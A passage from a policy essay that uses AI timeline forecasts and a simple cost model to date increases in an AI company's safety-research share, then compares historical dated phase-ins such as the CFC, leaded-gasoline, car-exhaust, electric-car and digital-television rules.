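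Nobody knows today's uplift well. A METR study measured at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. If Kokotajlo's other two guesses stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 puts Automated Coder in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company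 would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The probabilities they give for AI outperforming top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The METR report influenced this revision most, but most of the evidence behind it is not public. If Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's part in the acceleration is right, the report should count for somewhat less. The group's own methods also give different dates. One version of its model puts the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027, while extrapolating from what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

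Cotra's views have shifted at least as much. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably beat every human expert at remote work by the early 2030s. A year later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) said that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and chips matter about equally in this work, labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate of today's labor speedup to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its report and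 did not see the unredacted version.

### Task lengths and a slower view

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a date that is wrong by a year is off by 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold in task length. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, so a company that planned its safety work around them and was a year late would face models with horizons of nearly seven working weeks. From 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled about every seven months, the same mistake would have meant a factor of only about three.

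The estimated doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the current estimate is off by 10%, choosing a date that is wrong by a year would mean misjudging the time horizon by a factor of between 8 and 13. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace.

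Tenfold increases in task length are not always equally difficult for AI, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rises more steadily with the logarithm of task length outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, so the next tenfold increase will probably be harder than some past ones.

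The writer Ramez Naam doubts that the benchmark describes real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it could do at Google. The length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is good evidence that AI performs much worse on messy work than on tidy tests. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data and is the company where METR found the acceleration.

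Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast slower progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that if growth in computing power halves, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete halves too. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they expected AI to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. Their model assumes that chips limit progress and labor does not, so AI researchers cannot speed up progress by working faster. METR's report suggests that they have already sped it up. Even the 2029 date now looks late, because a task length of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a working month by about September 2027. Slower progress is still quite possible if spending on chips stalls.

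### How far the forecasts have moved

A forecaster's estimates can change over time as much as they differ from other forecasters' estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecasts over the years for when AI will outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

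| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

A company that set its date by Kokotajlo's median would have chosen 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. By November 2026 the group was talking about 2027 again. Each change had sensible reasons. The April 2026 revision, for instance, came after METR had improved its tests, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length required for Automated Coder from three years to one. But a schedule that followed these revisions would have been useless for deciding when to hire.

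Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. The main exception was company leaders, who expected developments within six months that took six to 18 months.

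Not every forecast may need shortening. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this guess was much too low, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess, though the newer tasks are harder and the figures are not directly comparable. The March measurement was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, AI takes more than a year to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top.

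### The best date under a simple model

A company can still choose sensibly without knowing the danger point, as long as it has a rough forecast and some idea of what each kind of mistake costs. Call the danger point τ and the scheduled date T. Suppose that every month by which the share rises too early costs a, and every month by which it rises too late costs b:

expected cost = a × (expected months early) + b × (expected months late)

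To find the best T, imagine moving the date one month later. If the danger point is still to come, the company was going to be early, and the move saves it a. The chance of this is 1 − P(τ < T), where P(τ < T) is the chance that the danger point comes before the date. If the danger point has already passed, the move makes the company another month late and costs it b. Waiting pays as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

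a × (1 − P(τ < T)) = b × P(τ < T)

Collecting the terms with P(τ < T) on one side gives

P(τ < T) = a ÷ (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right side is one half and the company should choose the median. Being late may well be worse, because a company can move chips back but cannot go back and start research sooner. If being late is nine times as bad, the right side is one tenth, and the company should choose the 10th percentile, accepting a one in ten chance of being late. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

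The rule makes some disagreements among forecasters less important. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for Automated Coder were 26 months apart, but their 10th percentiles were only five months apart, so they could still recommend nearly the same date. Lifland's 90th percentile of 2070 has no effect on the date.

You can also use the rule in reverse to see what a proposed date assumes. The invented schedule of 10%, 20% and 40% reaches 40% in January 2028. The November forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything by then, and the danger point can hardly come after AI reaches that level. At 35%, the date is right only if being a month late is less than twice as bad as being a month early. At 65%, it is right only if being late is about half as bad as being early, and few people who want a safety schedule believe either of these.

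### A worked example

Suppose a company's forecast for the danger point is lognormal, with a median of 24 months from now and a sigma of 0.8. The logarithm of the waiting time then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the danger point has about a two in three chance of falling between month 11 and month 53. Kokotajlo's August forecast for Automated Coder has almost the same shape, with percentiles at about 5, 15 and 44 months.

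Any percentile of this forecast comes from the formula

T = 24 × e^(0.8 × z)

where z is how many standard deviations the percentile lies from the middle of the bell curve. For the 10th percentile z is −1.28, so the best date at a cost ratio of nine to one is month 8.6. If lateness costs only three times as much as earliness, the company should choose the 25th percentile, where z is −0.67, and the date is month 14.

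Both dates come well before the median, and greater uncertainty would make them earlier still. With the same median and a sigma of 1, the 10th percentile is month 6.7. If being late is the worse mistake, uncertainty about timelines is a reason to start sooner, though people often give it as a reason to wait.

Suppose the company commits to month 8.6, and soon afterwards new evidence halves the median to 12 months. If the company keeps that date, the chance of being late rises from 10% to 34%. To bring the chance back to 10%, it would have to move the date to month 4.3, which may not leave enough time to hire anyone. If the median doubled to 48 months instead, the chance of being late would fall to about 2%, and managers would have a reasonable argument for postponing.

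### Lead time

Forecasts usually give the arrival of some AI system, and safety work has to begin before that to bear fruit. If it needs a lead time of L months, the danger point comes L months before the system. Every possible danger point moves earlier by the same amount, and so does each percentile:

best date = chosen percentile of the system's arrival − L

If the 24-month forecast is for the dangerous system itself, and safety work needs six months of lead time, the date at nine to one moves from month 8.6 to month 2.6. With nine months of lead time, the best date was about twelve days ago, so the company should raise the share at once. At three to one, it could still wait five months. A company that has already included the lead time in its forecast should not subtract it again.

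If companies need the higher share nine months before the Automated Coder milestone, the same subtraction from the 10th percentiles of the August forecasts gives a best date between April and September 2026. This supports the AI Futures Project's advice to start a pilot minimum immediately, although its forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

### Testing the assumptions

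Of all the inputs, people are least likely to agree on the cost ratio. Grace would put it very high, while someone who fears that a slowdown would scare investors away for good might put it below one. But a mistake about the ratio can add surprisingly little to the expected cost. The table shows the expected cost of four dates under the worked forecast, counting each month early as 1.

| Date for the higher share | If lateness costs 3 times as much | If lateness costs 9 times as much |
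|---|---|---|
| At once | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Month 8.6 | 25.4 | 26.9 |
| Month 14 | 23.8 | 30.9 |
| Month 24 | 29.0 | 59.0 |

The loss is about 7% above its minimum if a company chooses month 8.6 and the true ratio is three to one, and about 15% above if it chooses month 14 and the true ratio is nine to one. Using the median more than doubles the loss at nine to one. Raising the share immediately results in a loss only 23% higher than choosing the best date, so a company that cannot settle on a forecast does not lose much by raising the share without one.

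The harm from choosing the wrong date may also not grow in proportion to the error. If a company loses control of an AI system, being one month late could be as bad as being twelve months late. Suppose being late does a fixed amount of harm K, however long the delay, while each month of earliness still does harm a. The company should then wait until the chance that the danger point comes in the next month, given that it has not come yet, reaches a ÷ K. If K equals the harm from 35 months of earliness, that threshold is about 2.8% and the date is again about month 8.6. If K equals the harm from 100 months, the threshold is 1% and the date is about month 4. Each extra month of earliness may also do more harm than the last, since political support and a lead over China can both run out, and that would push the date later.

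A more awkward problem is that the rule depends on the early end of the forecast, where there is the least evidence. The forecast event should arrive before the 10th-percentile date about one time in ten, but nobody has made enough of these forecasts to check whether it does. The most aggressive August model gave the speedup a probability of less than 4%, which suggests that the forecasts may put too little probability on early dates.

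The schedule can also move the danger point. If the extra safety work takes computing power from capabilities research, dangerous systems arrive later. At Gan's three days per percentage point, a 20-point increase would delay them by roughly two months. But a higher share slows research only once it is in force, so it can't delay a danger point that comes before the date. Pull-forward may instead bring the danger point closer.

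The gain from slowing down may not last. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that nearly every method of slowing AI leaves an overhang, or unused capacity (such as chips moved to safety) that allows fast progress later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think the extra time is often still worth having, because the limits may last or governments may lift them gradually. A company choosing a date therefore has to include in its forecast what happens if a later government repeals the schedule.

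### One large step or several small ones

Raising the safety share in a single jump is best when the forecast is good. When the forecast is poor, splitting the increase into steps usually limits the damage, provided that the first half of the increase does more than half of the good. For example, suppose each month that the full increase is late does 9 units of harm, and each month that it is early does 1. Suppose also that when only half of the increase is late or early, the monthly harm is a quarter as large.

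| Danger point | One jump at month 14 | Half at month 8, half at month 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 108 | 81 |
| Month 8 | 54 | 27 |
| Month 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Month 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Month 26 | 12 | 9 |

The single jump works better if the danger point falls close to month 14. The two steps work better if the jump would come more than about two months late or more than five months early. No forecast in this field is accurate to within a few months.

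The advantage of two steps depends on the assumption about the halfway point. If half of the increase did half of the good and caused half of the loss from being early, the two steps would never beat the jump in the table. Gan's learning formula falls in between. Going from 5% to 15% provides about 59% of the extra learning that going from 5% to 25% would, so a company at the halfway point still suffers 41% of the loss from being late. If the danger point is at month 8 and being early causes half as much loss at the halfway point, the two steps would have a loss of 44, compared with 54 for the jump. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the one in the table.

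Steps have other advantages that the table leaves out. If the first step takes 10 of the 50 percentage points that capabilities research uses in Gan's baseline, that research slows to about 89% of its previous pace. Progress that would have taken 12 months takes more than 13, which leaves more time to take the second step before the danger point. The company and its auditors also learn from the first step while the stakes are low. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting the rules at about 5% before going to 25% for this reason. And if the forecast changes between steps, as it did twice in 2026, a government can bring the next step forward without starting from nothing.

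The percentile rule can set a date for each step, and so the spacing between them. Under Gan's formula, each percentage point between 5% and 10% adds twice as much to learning as each point between 20% and 40%, so delaying the early points does more harm. If being late is nine times as bad as being early for the step to 10%, it is about 6.4 times as bad for the step to 20% and 4.5 times as bad for the step to 40%. With the 24-month forecast, the rule puts the three steps at months 8.6, 10 and 11.6. The whole increase would take three months, whereas the invented schedule spreads it over a year. A company that wanted the slower schedule would have to justify it on other grounds, such as the time it needs to hire safety researchers and free up chips.

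## Dated phase-ins in pollution and broadcasting law

Refiners, carmakers and broadcasters have asked governments for more time on similar grounds, and have not always received it. Governments kept the strictest dates for leaded gasoline and brought forward the dates for ending ozone-destroying chemicals. But they delayed limits on car exhaust by five or six years, delayed the end of analog television by four months, and dropped California's first electric car quotas before they began.

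### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set dates for cutting them. Each industrial country had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years.

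The *Montreal Protocol* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which governments can count in tons. The base year had ended before governments signed in September 1987, so no country could raise its allowance by making more CFCs beforehand.

Governments soon decided that the cuts were too small and too slow. The table shows the dates for industrial countries.

| Where governments met | CFC consumption at least halved | CFC consumption ended |
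|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | July 1998 | No date |
| London, 1990 | January 1995 | January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | January 1994 | January 1996 |

They could move so fast because the treaty has an adjustment procedure. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes. A government can then propose new amounts or dates, six months before a meeting of the members. If the members try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing and most of the industrial countries voting. Under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision "shall be binding on all Parties", including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it, without ratification by any parliament.

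Adding a new chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Copenhagen dates, however, bound every member, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, so no country could keep the 1998 date by doing nothing. Governments agreed on a later set of changes on December 7, 1995, and most of them took effect about eight months later, on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

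Governments had two reasons to use the procedure to set earlier dates. Ozone loss turned out to be worse than they had assumed in 1987, and industry found replacements. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review of research on how companies respond to such rules, Hart (2018) reports that manufacturers innovated partly because they expected to find new compounds that would work in existing air conditioners. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that the new propellants and pumps for spray cans were cheaper than the old ones.

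### Lead in gasoline

American refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Lead damages children's brains and ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust. In 1973 the EPA planned to reduce the average lead content of gasoline from large refineries to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1980. The cuts were supposed to begin in 1975, but the agency postponed them until 1979 (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

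| From | Grams of lead per gallon | Base |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 | All gasoline |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All gasoline |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded gasoline only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| 1996 | Ban | |

The limit rose in 1982 because the EPA began averaging lead over leaded gasoline only, instead of all gasoline. Under the old rule, a refinery that made half of its gasoline without lead could put a gram in each gallon of the rest and still average 0.5 grams. As drivers replaced old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel, the average fell even if refineries put just as much lead in each leaded gallon. The EPA expected the new rule to remove about a third more lead.

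In March 1985, the EPA (1985) reported that 16% of vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded. It now expected refiners to use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988, two thirds more than it had predicted in 1982. So it cut the limit on lead in gasoline by more than half from July 1985, giving refiners only four months' notice, and cut the new limit by 80% the following January.

The 1985 account is more believable than the one the EPA gave when it announced the final ban in 1996. In the later account, the EPA described its 1973 standards as aiming for a tenth of a gram by 1986, as if it had carried out a 13-year plan on time, but it did not propose that limit until 1984. The phasedown is therefore good evidence that a short, late schedule can hold, but poor evidence that a long one can.

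Refiners could meet the 1986 date partly because they could bank early reductions. If a refinery made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline at 0.3 grams a gallon while the limit was 0.5, it banked 20 million grams of lead. After the limit fell to 0.1, it could use those grams to make another 100 million gallons at 0.3, or sell them to another refinery. Refiners had until the end of 1987 to use their banked grams, and from 1988 each refinery had to meet the limit on its own.

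The EPA had predicted that refiners would bank between 7.0 and 9.1 billion grams of lead, and they banked 10.6 billion. Newell and Rogers conclude that banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars and brought the lead reductions forward. Banking is the kind of credit for early compliance that the economists who studied truck sales recommended. But it also meant that many refiners exceeded the 0.1 limit in 1986 and 1987, so the limit took legal effect two years before every refinery met it. The flexible rules probably also led to more violations and more work for inspectors.

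The Reagan administration put the lead rules under review in 1981, and Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that everyone expected it to loosen them. The EPA tightened them instead, and many refiners that had long opposed the rules came to oppose weakening them. Newell and Rogers explain that several large refiners had already paid for equipment that replaced lead. Looser limits would have spared smaller competitors the same expense. A company that has already moved its chips to safety research might defend a schedule for the same reason.

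Refiners cut lead without inventing anything new, by running existing equipment harder, using other additives, and installing known processes for making better fuel. By 1988, lead use had fallen to less than 1% of its peak. In the Federal Register (1996), the EPA credited the orderly timetable, the banking and trading, and "aggressive enforcement".

### The 90% cut in car exhaust

Congress asked for something much harder when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1970. New cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbon fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Nobody was sure how carmakers would do it. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor, said that industries might be asked to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls such rules technology-forcing,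 because they require results that companies can so far achieve only in experiments or pilot projects.

The law allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year. He had to find that a delay was essential to the public interest or public health, that the carmaker had tried in good faith, and that the technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences also had to have found no sign that it was available. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) records what happened when carmakers applied. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, refused five companies in May 1972. Four of them went to court, and in February 1973 the judges ordered him to reconsider. They reasoned that if he wrongly refused a delay, car production might stop, which would be worse than a year of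 extra pollution. In the terms of the percentile rule, they thought enforcing the limits too early would do more harm than enforcing them too late.

Ruckelshaus granted carmakers the one-year extension in April 1973, but he set temporary limits for that year. The limits were stricter in California, where carmakers sold about a tenth of their cars.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
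|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| Temporary 1975 limit, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Postponed limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Even outside California, the temporary limits were more than halfway from the 1974 limits to the postponed ones. Ruckelshaus thought that most models sold there could comply without catalytic converters, but about 83% of new American cars had them in 1975. A postponement with a temporary limit of this kind gives up much less pollution reduction than one that keeps the old limit.

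In 1974 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits again, to 1978, according to *Milestones*, the EPA's chronology. In 1977 it moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide deadlines to 1981, and it raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. New cars met the revised limits in 1981, five years after the original deadline for nitrogen oxides.

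Carmakers may not have needed all of that time. Muskie (1977), in *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet*, told the Senate that several 1977 models already met limits proposed for 1979 "without trying". He complained that the EPA had granted every waiver the industry asked for. Muskie was defending his own law and left out the EPA's refusals in 1972, but the test results are hard to dismiss.

Carmakers mostly waited to install the equipment until they had to. The share of new cars with fuel injection or more advanced converters, which also remove nitrogen oxides, rose from under 5% in 1980 to 69% in 1981, when the strictest limits took effect. When a regulator postpones the date, the industry therefore postpones the work as well. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) studies how the 1970 law brought these controls into use, and Hart cites it for the view that companies innovate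 when they believe the regulator will enforce the rule. New American vehicles now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than new vehicles did in 1967, according to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2022).

### California's electric car quotas

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles. The required share of the cars and small trucks they produced for California was 2% in model years 1998 to 2000 and 5% in 2001 and 2002. From 2003, it was 10% for nearly all carmakers. Of the five cases, this is the closest to a rising safety share, because it required companies to devote a growing percentage of their output to something they would rather not make.

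None of the three steps took effect on time. The California Air Resources Board's *Updated Informative Digest* records that in 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 through 2002, to give the technology more time, and kept the 10% quota. In exchange, the seven companies agreed to place more than 1,800 electric cars in the state over three years. If they sold a million eligible cars there a year (an invented figure), the 2% quota would have required 60,000 over three years.

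The board then kept the 10% requirement but changed what counted toward it. *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 1999) describes how, in November 1998, the board began giving partial credit to very clean cars that still had measurable exhaust. By 2001, a large carmaker could meet the 10% with only 2% pure zero-emission vehicles, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*. Hybrids and clean gasoline cars could supply the rest.

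Credits for individual cars grew as well. Under the 2003 rules, a hydrogen fuel-cell car that went into service by 2008 earned 40 credits. A company selling 100,000 cars a year needed 2,000 credits for the 2%, so 50 fuel-cell cars would have been enough. That is one car in 2,000, although the rule's headline requirement was still one in ten. A safety quota could shrink in the same way if auditors gave extra credit for work they considered especially valuable.

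General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued over the 2001 rules, and in June 2002 a federal judge blocked the board from enforcing them for 2003 and 2004 models. Some of the credits for hybrids depended on fuel economy, which only the federal government may regulate. These credits were a concession that made the quota easier to meet, but they also gave the companies grounds to challenge the whole program. The board rewrote the rules and moved the start to 2005.

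The underlying problem was the battery. The board had expected electric cars to get cheaper, but by 2003 their cost had not dropped significantly. Hart calls the quota an example of overreach that led to a decade of lobbying and litigation and little new vehicle development. The board kept its goal and revised the program in 2008 and 2012. In 2022, when many companies were already selling electric cars, it adopted new standards for model years 2026 to 2035. In 2025 the federal government moved to revoke California's permission to enforce them, which the state calls illegal.

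### The end of analog television

The change from analog to digital television is the only one of the five cases in which a legislature replaced an event trigger with a date. Congress and the broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wanted stations to stop analog broadcasts by December 31, 2006, so that the government could auction the frequencies or give them to the emergency services. But a 1997 law let a station continue past that date until more than 85% of households in its area had a digital subscription service, a digital set or a converter (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

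Viewers bought digital equipment more slowly than Congress had expected. Their old sets would keep working until enough viewers had bought new equipment, so they had little reason to hurry.

In February 2006 a new law set a single date, February 17, 2009, for the whole country to switch to digital television. Congress did this partly to reduce the deficit, since it expected the spectrum auction to raise between $10 billion and $20 billion, according to Internet News' *DTV Transition Date Set*. Each year of delay therefore had a cost that the government could put in a budget. A safety schedule has no comparable buyers waiting to pay when it takes effect.

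The February 2009 deadline was almost kept. The government was giving households coupons for boxes that let old televisions receive digital signals, but on January 5 it announced that the money had run out. Three days later, President-elect Obama's advisers asked Congress for a delay. Nielsen, which measures television audiences, estimated that 6.5 million households, or about 6%, would lose all reception in February. Supporters of the delay cited this figure in *Digital TV Delay Act* (2009). Congress moved the date to June 12 and provided $650 million more for coupons.

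Six percent is well below the 15% in the old test. The test applied area by area and counted households slightly differently, but most of the country would probably have passed it by then. The fixed date had helped people get ready, but Congress still thought too many were unprepared. Hundreds of stations stopped their analog broadcasts on February 17 anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* (2009). The new law let the FCC allow early switches, so stations that had prepared for February did not have to wait for viewers elsewhere to be ready.

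### Which features went with dates that held

The table compares the cases on five features that might help a date to hold or cause it to slip.

| | Countable quantity | Known substitutes | Few regulated firms | Procedure for changing dates | Official free to grant extensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Tons | Promising, then available | Few large producers | Vote that binds all members | No | Moved earlier |
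| Lead, 1985–86 | Grams per gallon | Yes | No, over 200 refineries | New EPA rule | Yes, by changing the rule | Held, with banking |
| Car exhaust | Grams per mile | Experimental | Yes | New act of Congress | For one year only | Five or six years late |
| California quotas | Share of cars sold | Too expensive | Seven at first | New board rule | Yes, by changing the rule | Dropped, later revived |
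| Analog television | Stations on the air | Yes | No, over 1,000 stations | New act of Congress | No | Four months late |

Of the possible explanations, whether a substitute was already known fits the results best. Refiners and broadcasters could buy what they needed, while carmakers in California could not build an electric car that many people would pay for. CFCs and car exhaust fit less clearly, because industry had not finished developing the alternatives when governments set the first dates.

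All five rules had a countable quantity, so that can't explain why some schedules held better than others. California's experience suggests that who can change the counting method matters more. Having few firms to regulate did not seem to help. Dates held for hundreds of refineries and moved only slightly for more than a thousand stations, but slipped badly for a handful of carmakers. A few large companies are easier to inspect, but they can also organize a lawsuit more easily.

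A procedure for changing dates can tighten a schedule or loosen it. Members of the Montreal Protocol used regular assessments to bring dates forward, while California's board reviewed its quotas every two years and mostly loosened them. The treaty's procedure may have helped because members had to change dates jointly, so no government could postpone them for its own industry, but it could not have supplied substitutes for the chemicals being phased out.

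The CFC and television deadlines held, and officials had little freedom to extend them. The lead deadline also held, even though the EPA could have rewritten its 1985 limits, much as it had postponed the original ones. A sixth rule, which required American carmakers to fit airbags or something equivalent from 1973, provides better evidence on the effect of this freedom. It applied to the same companies in the same country and decade as the exhaust limits, but the car safety agency could delay its own rule, while the EPA needed Congress for any delay beyond a year. Airbags took nearly 20 years to become compulsory.

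Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, conclude that politics and the regulatory process caused the difference, and that neither technology was much harder or more expensive to adopt than the other. Lee and colleagues doubt this, arguing that an early working airbag or converter is little evidence of how much carmakers and their suppliers still had to do together before they could build it into every car. Both explanations could be partly right, but the comparison still favors a schedule that the responsible agency cannot postpone on its own.

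Five chosen cases cannot show that any of these features caused a date to hold. If each feature were assigned by coin flip, there would still be about a 28% chance that at least one of the five perfectly separated the dates that held from the others. These cases are also well known because something notable happened in them, and they leave out many ordinary deadlines that companies quietly met or missed. Legislators are more willing to set a firm date when they can see that companies can meet it, so the availability of substitutes may explain both the firmness and the result. Hart lists twelve conditions that make companies more likely to innovate under a rule, and warns that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees innovation.

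### Where a safety share differs

In most of these cases, the harm was already happening. According to *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985), the EPA expected its 1986 lead limit to spare 172,000 children from ill effects in that year alone. A year's delay would have seriously harmed many of those children, but the limit would have done nearly as much good the following year. Exhaust limits that took effect in 1981 instead of 1975 still cleaned the air for decades. Ozone loss builds up over many years, so a late cut in the chemicals that cause it is worse than an early one but still worth making. Analog television did no harm, and ending it late mainly delayed other uses of its frequencies.

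A higher safety share may do no good if it comes long after the danger point. People reasonably count the exhaust limits as a success despite a delay of five or six years. The same delay in a safety schedule could outlast the period in which the extra research would matter. A delay of a few months would be easier to make up.

Officials also had a reason to keep their dates or bring them forward because the harm already existed, and new studies of children's blood and new measurements of the ozone layer came out while the rules were in force. In automated AI research, by contrast, clear evidence that a safety share is too low may come too late to help.

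Compliance is easier in one way for an AI company than it was for a carmaker in 1998, because good electric cars did not yet exist, whereas an AI company can move chips from capabilities research to safety research this month. When the deadline arrives, the company is in a position closer to a refiner's. But a safety share measures only effort, unlike the refiners' standard, which was set in grams of the harmful substance itself, lead.

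There may also be much less time to change an AI schedule. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government has to circulate its proposal six months before the vote, and the 1995 changes then took another eight months to come into force. That total of 14 months is quick for a treaty. In Gan's model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed. If a government proposed an earlier date when the period began and the process took as long, the new date would take effect with four months left.

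## Dates set before an uncertain technology arrives

A company that schedules increases in its safety share has to pick dates before the danger exists, and perhaps before anyone has agreed how to count safety research. Two recent sets of deadlines match that situation more closely than the pollution and broadcasting rules did. The US government set dates for replacing encryption that a powerful enough quantum computer could break, although nobody had built one. The European Union set dates for its rules on high-risk AI before the technical standards for following them existed.

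### A deadline for replacing encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of very small particles, could solve some of these problems quickly. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer.

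In 2022 a presidential memorandum set 2035 as the goal for moving US government systems to post-quantum cryptography, before any standards for it were finished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first three in August 2024 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). No quantum computer can yet break the old encryption. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies, says only that one could arrive "in the coming decade".

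Other dates followed the 2035 goal:

| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial products for national security systems | Able to use the new methods | From 2027 |
| Older national security systems | Phased out if they cannot use the new methods | By 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | New methods for agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | New methods for digital signatures | End of 2031 |
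| Anyone following NIST's standards | Old methods discouraged, then forbidden | After 2030, then after 2035 |

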